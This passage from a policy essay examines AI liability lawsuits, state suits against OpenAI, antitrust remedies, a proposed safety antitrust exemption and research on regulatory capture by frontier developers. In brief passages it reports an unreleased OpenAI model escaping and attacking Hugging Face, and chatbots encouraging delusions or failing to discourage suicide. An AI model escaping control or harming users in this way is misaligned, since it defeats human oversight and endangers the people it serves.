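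Two bills in 2025 proposed to limit developers' liability in return for certification or disclosure. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 with Fathom's backing. As introduced, it would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but it did not pass that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The RISE Act has not become law.

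The case for such bargains is that certification can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, and developers have more reason to volunteer if they get something in return. The danger is that a weak certifier's approval would count for more than a jury's judgement. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing to lower their standards, but they would still have an incentive to do so because developers would choose which one to join.

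Others distrust special rules of any kind. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that ordinary tort, contract and criminal law can already govern AI, and that laws written for a particular technology invite capture by large companies. General rules are harder for one industry to influence because they also apply to everyone else. Dickinson's position is close to a16z's, but it still leaves the industry exposed to liability. Character.AI, which a16z had backed, faced some of its worst trouble under ordinary tort law.

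### Which claims have survived

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. Conway treated the app as a product for strict liability where the claims arose from design defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. SoftwareSeni's *Character AI Lawsuits 2026* reports that the negligence claim also survived.

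A ruling at this stage means only that the law would allow the claim if the plaintiff's account were true. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the case then settled. No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

The distinction between design and content comes from suits against social media companies. Section 230, a federal law, protects internet platforms from many claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs have tried to avoid it by suing over how a product works. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will use the same strategy against AI companies after verdicts against Meta in March 2026, one for $6 million. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's design claims against Meta proceed, according to Tech Justice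 Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026).

Two other rulings let AI cases proceed on narrower grounds. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the decision depended on whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court, so it reveals little about the strength of the claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google was ordered to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI made about him.

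A California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review), and by 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Families suing over deaths were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

### The states sue over safety promises

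On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. All but Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued after the eight states did, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, links the states' new interest in AI to Meta's agreement in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

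These are mainly consumer protection suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, read the complaints and found that the main charge was that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

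The states' complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that its stated commitment to safety was a façade. A company's published safety statements can therefore be used to argue for its liability as well as against it, but no court has yet decided these complaints.

None of the rulings described here depended on a safety framework, and it appears to be an open question whether a court would accept following one as reasonable care. These frameworks mostly deal with weapons, hacking and loss of control, so they would be of limited use in deciding how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

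A 1932 case suggests how a court might treat safety frameworks. A federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A developer that followed "industry-consensus best practices", the term used in SB 53, could therefore still be held liable.

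### Forgotten, blocked or left to the courts?

Legislators considered liability rules, but the proposals failed for the ordinary reasons that expensive rules fail. Courts continued to hear liability claims under laws that mostly predate chatbots, and families filed more suits in California after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

A weaker form of displacement is more plausible for catastrophic risk. Weil's proposal needs new law or unusually bold judges, and no group has an obvious interest in lobbying for it. Trial lawyers represent people who have already been hurt, not the potential victims of a future catastrophe. Safety researchers might have campaigned for the proposal, but many put testing and frameworks first, which was reasonable because a lawsuit does little good after a pandemic. Still, their choice suited developers, who would much rather publish a framework than face a $50 billion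 damages award for a near miss.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is close to the kind of near miss Weil had in mind, since the escaped model did far less damage than it might have. The eight states' complaints cite the incident, and Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state consumer protection suit may therefore bring a frontier risk before a court without the need for a law specific to frontier AI.

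## Antitrust and other structural remedies

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for the damage its model does, but usually leaves the developer about as powerful as before. Some critics think this power is the main danger. They want governments to change who owns and controls the AI industry, and they suspect that the focus on testing models has distracted officials from doing so.

### Who controls what AI needs

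In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman describe the industry as four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the application sends it to a model that runs on specialised chips in a data centre. By the estimates they collected, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for graphics chips used in AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

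A company that controls one layer can use that control to gain power in the next. A cloud provider might charge rival developers more, copy their products, or make it expensive for them to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about national security, because a failure at one supplier could disrupt much of the economy, and about democracy, because a few wealthy companies would have great influence over politics and public information.

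Testing models does nothing about these problems. A model could pass every test for hacking and bioweapons while its owner decided which businesses could use it and at what price.

Concentration is firmer in some layers of the AI industry than in others. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. This weakens the case that a few companies have a lasting hold on models. It is weaker evidence against a lasting hold on chips and cloud computing, which DeepSeek's rivals and imitators still need.

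### Separation, equal treatment and public options

Narechania and Sitaraman think ordinary antitrust lawsuits are too slow, since each takes years and deals with one company's conduct. They prefer rules that shape the market in advance, many of them borrowed from the regulation of railways and telephones.

*Structural separation* limits the lines of business a company may enter. A 1906 US law barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same idea to cloud computing.

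Suppose a cloud company also develops its own model. It rents chips to a rival developer for $2 per chip-hour, and each chip-hour costs it $1.20 to provide. If training a model takes 50 million chip-hours, the rival pays the cloud company $100 million, of which $40 million is profit. The cloud company can train an equivalent model for $60 million. If chips run short, it can also serve its own team first.

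A separation rule would make the company sell either its cloud business or its model business. If it sold the model business, the new owner would rent chips as the rival does, and the cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. A rule as strict as the railway law would also cover investments, so Amazon could not rent chips to Anthropic while owning part of it.

Separation could leave customers paying more, because the integrated company could have passed on some of its $40 million saving and a separate developer could not. The separated cloud company might also still offer one large developer a discount that it refused to others. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore propose *non-discrimination* duties, which would require the cloud company to publish its prices and serve all customers on the same terms. These duties can also replace separation, but they are harder to enforce, because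 an official has to monitor how a company treats each customer rather than just check whether it owns a model developer.

A *public option* is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, such as a public computing facility. It would give researchers and small developers an alternative to private providers. California's SB 53 includes both frontier rules and a plan for a public computing cluster.

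### What competition authorities did

Competition authorities were studying the industry while other agencies were building their frontier policies. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the deals gave cloud companies rights such as a share of the developers' revenue and required developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could give investors sensitive information about the developers. The study did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any changes.

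Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed several partnerships under its merger rules and blocked none. It decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had great influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That July, an inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp.

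The American case against Google over internet search came closest to a structural remedy for AI. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including a large one in Anthropic. Anthropic helped defeat the proposal with an argument about competition rather than catastrophic risk. It told the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry.

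These inquiries are evidence against the idea that frontier risk made officials forget about market power. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, praised the American, British and European authorities for issuing a joint statement on antitrust enforcement in AI. The inquiries produced little because merger law depends on who controls whom, and because a study is not binding on companies.

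There is some evidence that the wider debate neglected market structure. Just before the Bletchley summit, Sitaraman and Narechania complained in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people discussing AI rules had said comparatively little about it. But their later article lists many subjects that had received attention, including bias, misinformation and liability, so frontier risk was only one of several subjects competing with market structure.

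Splitting the work between agencies can still leave gaps. Under Trump's 2026 testing framework, security officials cleared the "trusted partners" that would receive new models early. That decision also affects competition, since companies with early access gain an advantage over those without it. Madhavi Singh raised a similar concern on ProMarket about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the group of companies that used Mythos to find security flaws, and called for oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel.

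### A bill to let developers slow down together

Proposals to exempt developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety are the best evidence that frontier risk is displacing antitrust. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Three developers that agreed to hold back their new models for two months could face lawsuits, even if they did it to prevent a disaster.

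In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators also tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). On 23 July, Latta and three other members of Congress from both parties introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no House action after that.

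The sponsors mostly presented the bill as a defence against "distillation", which means training a cheap model on a better model's answers. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

The text goes further than that. It protects two kinds of cooperation:

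- Companies could share information or help each other to deal with a covered risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce such a risk.

The covered risks include theft by China and other named countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that could lead to one of these, but bias and high prices are not covered.

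Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than addressing the risk was insubstantial. They could therefore lose their protection because of an email about keeping prices up, but a customer who never learned of the agreement could hardly sue over it.

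The bill also gives competition less protection than Latta's June amendment did.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a joint delay | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who can ask a court to stop it | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| Grounds for stopping it | Bad faith, or unreasonably anticompetitive conduct | Failure to prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, or a likely overall increase in security risks |

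Under the July bill, the government could not stop a sincere safety agreement merely because it did great harm to customers.

The sponsors' summary says that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up a market would stay illegal, but the bill says so explicitly only for the sharing of information. A price agreement would presumably still be illegal, since it isn't a delay or limit on AI. The bill is less clear about two developers who each agree to hold back a different kind of product, which could divide the market between them.

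### Licensing a cartel?

The argument intensified in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and said some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

David Sacks told the developers to stop pretending that the law had to change "so you can form a cartel" (The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026). In FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal view, companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are seeking barriers against new competitors (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

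Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, which is different from working together on safety.

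Supporters of an exemption reply that no company can safely slow down alone. A developer that spends two more months testing a model can lose customers to its rivals, but none is at a disadvantage if they all wait. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this case and adds that fear of lawsuits prevents even modest cooperation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. The article, written by people who helped shape the bill, concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

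Official guidance might be enough to let companies share information. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used their 2026 inquiry into a replacement to ask for guidance on AI safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. An article in Just Security counters that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits, and that asking the agencies about each project can take months.

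A joint delay is a harder case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, so a safety motive may not make an agreement that restricts competition legal. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption for such agreements but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

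Another expert preferred regulation in advance. If a law made every American developer wait 60 days, no developer would have to delay alone, the companies wouldn't need a private agreement, and legislators would set the length of the delay in public. The exemption is most useful if Congress won't pass such a law, but then the companies decide how much safety the public gets.

### Has frontier risk displaced antitrust?

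The exemption is stronger evidence for displacement than anything in the history of liability, because frontier risk would be the reason for removing part of another remedy. Companies also sought the exemption deliberately, which Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture.

The bill's supporters were a broader group, however. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, lists Google and two technology trade associations, but also the Future of Life Institute and other groups worried about catastrophic risk. It does not list Anthropic or OpenAI. Sponsors who feared China had their own reason to want American companies to cooperate.

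Officials also resisted the idea. The head of one of the two federal antitrust agencies publicly expressed distrust of it within days of Amodei's essay, which we would not expect from someone who had absorbed developers' view of the problem. The bill would also leave the government free to block mergers or separate cloud companies from developers. So far, this attempt to displace antitrust has met considerable opposition.

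In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), AI Now's leaders Brennan, Kak and Myers West support disclosure by developers but warn that a weak federal law could make the industry look properly regulated and block stronger state rules. They also want strong antitrust enforcement. Sarah Myers West had advised the FTC on AI, so someone with this view has had a role in government.

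### Could more competition make AI less safe?

Officials might have a good reason to hesitate over structural remedies. Suppose each leading developer has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one releases such a model is about 14% with three developers and about 40% with ten. More rivals could also raise the 5%, because each developer would have less time to test before another released a similar model. A small testing institute would have to examine more models, and coordinating a slowdown would be harder among ten companies than among three.

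This objection is strongest against remedies that increase the number of frontier developers. Separating cloud companies from developers might not increase that number, though cheaper access to chips could. Separation might even help oversight. Regulators can use cloud providers to check how much computation a customer uses for training, and a provider with no stake in any developer would have less reason to protect one.

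Concentration can weaken oversight too. Britain's business secretary opposes compulsory testing partly for fear of losing access to American models. A government that could buy equally good models from ten suppliers would have less reason to fear losing any one of them.

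## Studies of who shaped officials' ideas

The history of a law can show when an idea reached a government, but seldom why an official believed it. A few researchers have tried to study influence more directly by interviewing policy experts, coding news stories and reading submissions to regulators. The industry message they found most often was that regulation holds back innovation, which is a very different idea from frontier risk.

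### What policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and with staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. One was with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

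Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Cultural capture through status and influence over the media each came up in 7. Kwak's other two mechanisms of cultural capture, identity and relationships, came up less often.

This ranking probably understates cognitive capture. Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting to include framing a problem in ways that favour industry, after which regulators may adopt the same goals and models of risk. The experts' main worry was therefore close to cognitive capture, even if fewer of them attributed it to admiration for technology executives.

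The experts described several conflicting framings, however. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, which directly supports the charge of cognitive capture. Others said companies wanted rules for uses instead of models, or told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. An expert who discussed status said executives promoted "the builders" as people who understand AI too well to fear it. An official who deferred to those builders would worry less about frontier risk.

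No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with banks. Most did not think American AI policy reflected capture yet, though many disliked how much influence industry had. In early 2024 there was little AI regulation to capture, and people outside government can more easily see who meets officials than what officials think.

### Counting capture in the news

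Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 from their own collection of stories, chosen because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms in all.

One of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", applies when officials adopt, repeat or only consider positions that industry favours while ignoring or diminishing others. This comes close to a code for cognitive capture, but it cannot show where an official got the position. A minister who concluded from trade figures that Europe was falling behind, and brushed objections aside, would get the same label as one who learned the argument from a lobbyist.

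Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. This is a normal method and catches simple oversights, but another team might well have arrived at a different total.

The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories the researchers had collected and 3% of the Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances are not an estimate of how common it is.

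Birhane and colleagues also recorded the narratives that people used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that rules are red tape (15%). Accounts of governments adopting industry's framing appeared most often alongside talk of competitiveness. None of the 11 recurring narratives was about catastrophic risk, although two of the events studied were summits on AI safety. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers might not have counted a company's request for frontier rules as a justification for capture. Even so, the study is better evidence that officials absorbed a case for deregulation than that they absorbed developers' idea of frontier risk.

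### What regulators received and what committees wrote

AI companies know things that officials do not, and some scholars fear the companies could overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then sorted the sources by type.

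Businesses cited less than most other commenters. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and the 38 included more civil society groups than companies.

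Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. That conclusion is sound but narrow, because they could not observe the comments' effects. A company that can brief officials in person has less need to cite sources in a comment. Counting citations also misses how a comment's assumptions frame the issue. A comment with no sources could persuade an agency that the only question is which models to test.

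Migineishvili and colleagues studied officials' own words. They compared the risks in 18 reports by state AI committees with those in 65 research documents that classify the dangers of AI.

| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
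| AI having dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Working worse for some groups than others | 17% | 50% |

Industry had plenty of access to at least some of these committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies and only three from civic groups. In their reports, the committees were enthusiastic about AI and worried mainly about bias, privacy and misinformation, which suggests that contact with industry was not enough to spread the frontier framing.

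The comparison has limits. Most of the reports date from 2024 or earlier, and ten of the committees were partly looking for ways to use AI in government, which gave them little reason to consider rogue models. The companies involved also may not have been the ones that warn about catastrophe. Still, the finding implies that if developers spread the idea of frontier risk, only a few did so, in a few capitals, while the industry at large was telling officials something else.

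### Safety researchers and their funders

The main rival account is that officials got the framing from researchers and philanthropists who already feared advanced AI. The companies also grew partly out of that fear. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that OpenAI and then Anthropic began with developers who worried about what firms such as Google would do with the technology, though they think market incentives later co-opted both companies. Developers and officials may therefore have learned the idea from the same people.

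Those people had the backing of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that its grants were paying the salaries of AI fellows in Washington through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most concerned with AI. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda through its fellows.

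That December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This is a more direct route into federal policy than any in the four studies, and it involves a think tank rather than a developer.

But the funder had ties to the developers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who long led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Politico found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were also funding a separate group of AI fellows in Senate offices. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that extra technical staff made Congress at least somewhat less likely to pass the most extreme forms of regulation.

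A grant is weak evidence of what its recipient believes. Foundations usually pick people who already share their concerns, and critics of the industry need funders too. For example, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group, among others, support the laboratory that produced the study of 100 news articles. Funders can still change policy without changing anyone's mind, because they choose which of several sincere people can afford to spend two years in a Senate office.

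Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a foundation's influence counts as capture only if it acts for the industry, because the regulated industry itself must steer the regulation. The distinction matters less in an older theory that the R Street Institute applies, "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to shut. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers, and the result would be the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules itself.

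The theory works best when safety groups and developers want the same law. In California, safety groups supported SB 1047 and most of the leading developers resisted it. Judging by the milder law that followed, safety groups had more influence over what the state regulated, and developers had more influence over how strictly it did so.

### Does Kwak's theory fit this community?

People have moved between developers and government in both directions. Jade Leung, one of the main contributors to the July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI testing institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who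 hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

*Identity* is the hardest of Kwak's mechanisms to apply here. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a government institute may have thought of herself as a safety researcher in both places, and may have left because she distrusted the company. The survey of Dutch financial supervisors suggested that a strong professional identity partly protects against loyalty to one's old industry. In AI, it might protect an official from a developer's commercial interests but not from the frontier framing, because safety researchers share that framing.

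*Status* mattered to some officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that politicians want to be near "the cool tech CEO". But eminent people disagreed about the risk, so an official who deferred to them still had to decide which ones to believe. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were overblown.

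There is more evidence of relationships between officials and developers. The economist Tyler Cowen's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes an "off the books" form of regulation in which the major developers keep America's national security officials informed of their progress. The Trump administration briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when it was considering its testing order in May 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. One of Wei and colleagues' experts pointed out that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry.

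Safety advocates had noticed the danger themselves. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warned that AI experts cluster in certain places, where regulators mix with companies' staff. It also warned that officials are easier to influence informally when they apply broad standards at their discretion instead of fixed rules. Testing agreements with developers leave officials this kind of discretion.

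This evidence shows only that officials had contact with developers, which is also how officials learn what a model can do. Kwak could cite studies of how relationships change people's behaviour, but the research on AI policy includes nothing comparable. Researchers could adapt the Dutch survey for the staff of AI safety institutes and check whether former company employees judge the same test results more leniently than their colleagues do.

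### Safety on whose terms?

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was too narrow, because whether a system is safe also depends on the people and institutions around it. For example, an engineer can make a benefits system follow its instructions, but engineering can't settle whether those instructions are fair to claimants. In Lazar and Nelson's view, claimants should have a say in what "safe" means.

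Nelson had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. It covered discrimination, privacy and people's right to deal with a human being instead of a machine. American officials therefore had a developed alternative nine months before the frontier papers and the companies' voluntary commitments appeared. The Blueprint was not binding, and it lost some prominence once frontier models became the main subject, although Biden's order kept many of its concerns.

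Safety researchers reply that the two agendas are compatible. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself called for urgent action on existing harms, and almost anyone would consider a model that can help design a pathogen dangerous. Survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, also offer some support. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

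This is a good answer to the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but a weaker one to Lazar and Nelson, who asked who gets to set the priorities. Officials can sincerely worry about discrimination and still fund a testing institute whose staff all come from machine learning and national security. Institutes also have fixed budgets, and Britain's institute dropped bias from its priorities in 2025.

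### Persuaded by evidence, or by convenience?

The evidence is only a partly convincing explanation for officials' views in 2023, since Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought no model then in use had the severe capabilities they feared. Officials who acted that year were relying on forecasts and had to decide whose to trust. Relying on forecasts was not foolish, because waiting for proof of a catastrophic risk defeats the purpose of preventing it.

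The explanation has since become much stronger. By the end of 2026, British testers had seen models break the institute's hardest hacking test, and an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face. The strongest evidence comes from the Trump administration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The Algorithmic Bridge notes that fifteen months later, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, the New York Times called the administration's plans for testing a "stark reversal". Officials who disliked both the safety movement and Anthropic had changed their position after a model could do what the movement had predicted.

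Evidence depends on where people look, though. Governments built institutes to search for dangerous capabilities, so they have a growing supply of results about them. None built a comparable body to count the applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects. The test results are real, but they cannot show that the danger they measure deserves more attention than one that nobody is measuring.

Convenience explains a lot of what remains. Voluntary testing and rules for a handful of developers take little work to run, and an overworked civil servant might choose them for that reason alone, whatever she thought about the risk of human extinction from AI.

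This account is hard to separate from capture because a rule that is cheap for the government is often light for developers too. Compulsory audits are an exception, since developers pay for them and they cost the state fairly little. Illinois required them, but California removed them from SB 53 before passing it. The cost to the government cannot fully explain that decision. Ordinary pressure from companies could explain it without any change in how legislators understood AI.

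### Capture or authorship?

The columnist Timothy Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word. It usually means that companies gain control of a regulator that already exists. Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News, gives the example of airlines gaining control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) calls the result in AI robbery too, but replies that AI companies don't need to capture anything because big business is "the father of the regulations" and has had custody from the start.

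R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how cognitive capture could happen without a conspiracy. The public grows anxious, and legislators who want rules but lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. Trump's testing framework, which officials designed with developers, fits this description well.

Other rules have more complicated origins, since non-profits, advocacy groups and European legislators all contributed to them. Companies can also borrow from governments. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's observation that Anthropic's leaked bill describes catastrophic risks in language that mirrors California's SB 53. The company had taken its definition of catastrophe from a statute that had itself taken the idea of a published safety framework from companies.

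Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers the writing of laws as well as their enforcement, so Carney's objection does not defeat the charge, but it does affect which remedies would work. Cooling-off periods and rules on private meetings protect an agency that already has its own mission, so they come too late if companies shape a rule before any agency exists. Wei and colleagues recommend giving other groups access at the earliest stages of policymaking and building up expertise in government and civil society, so that legislators can consult people outside the companies.
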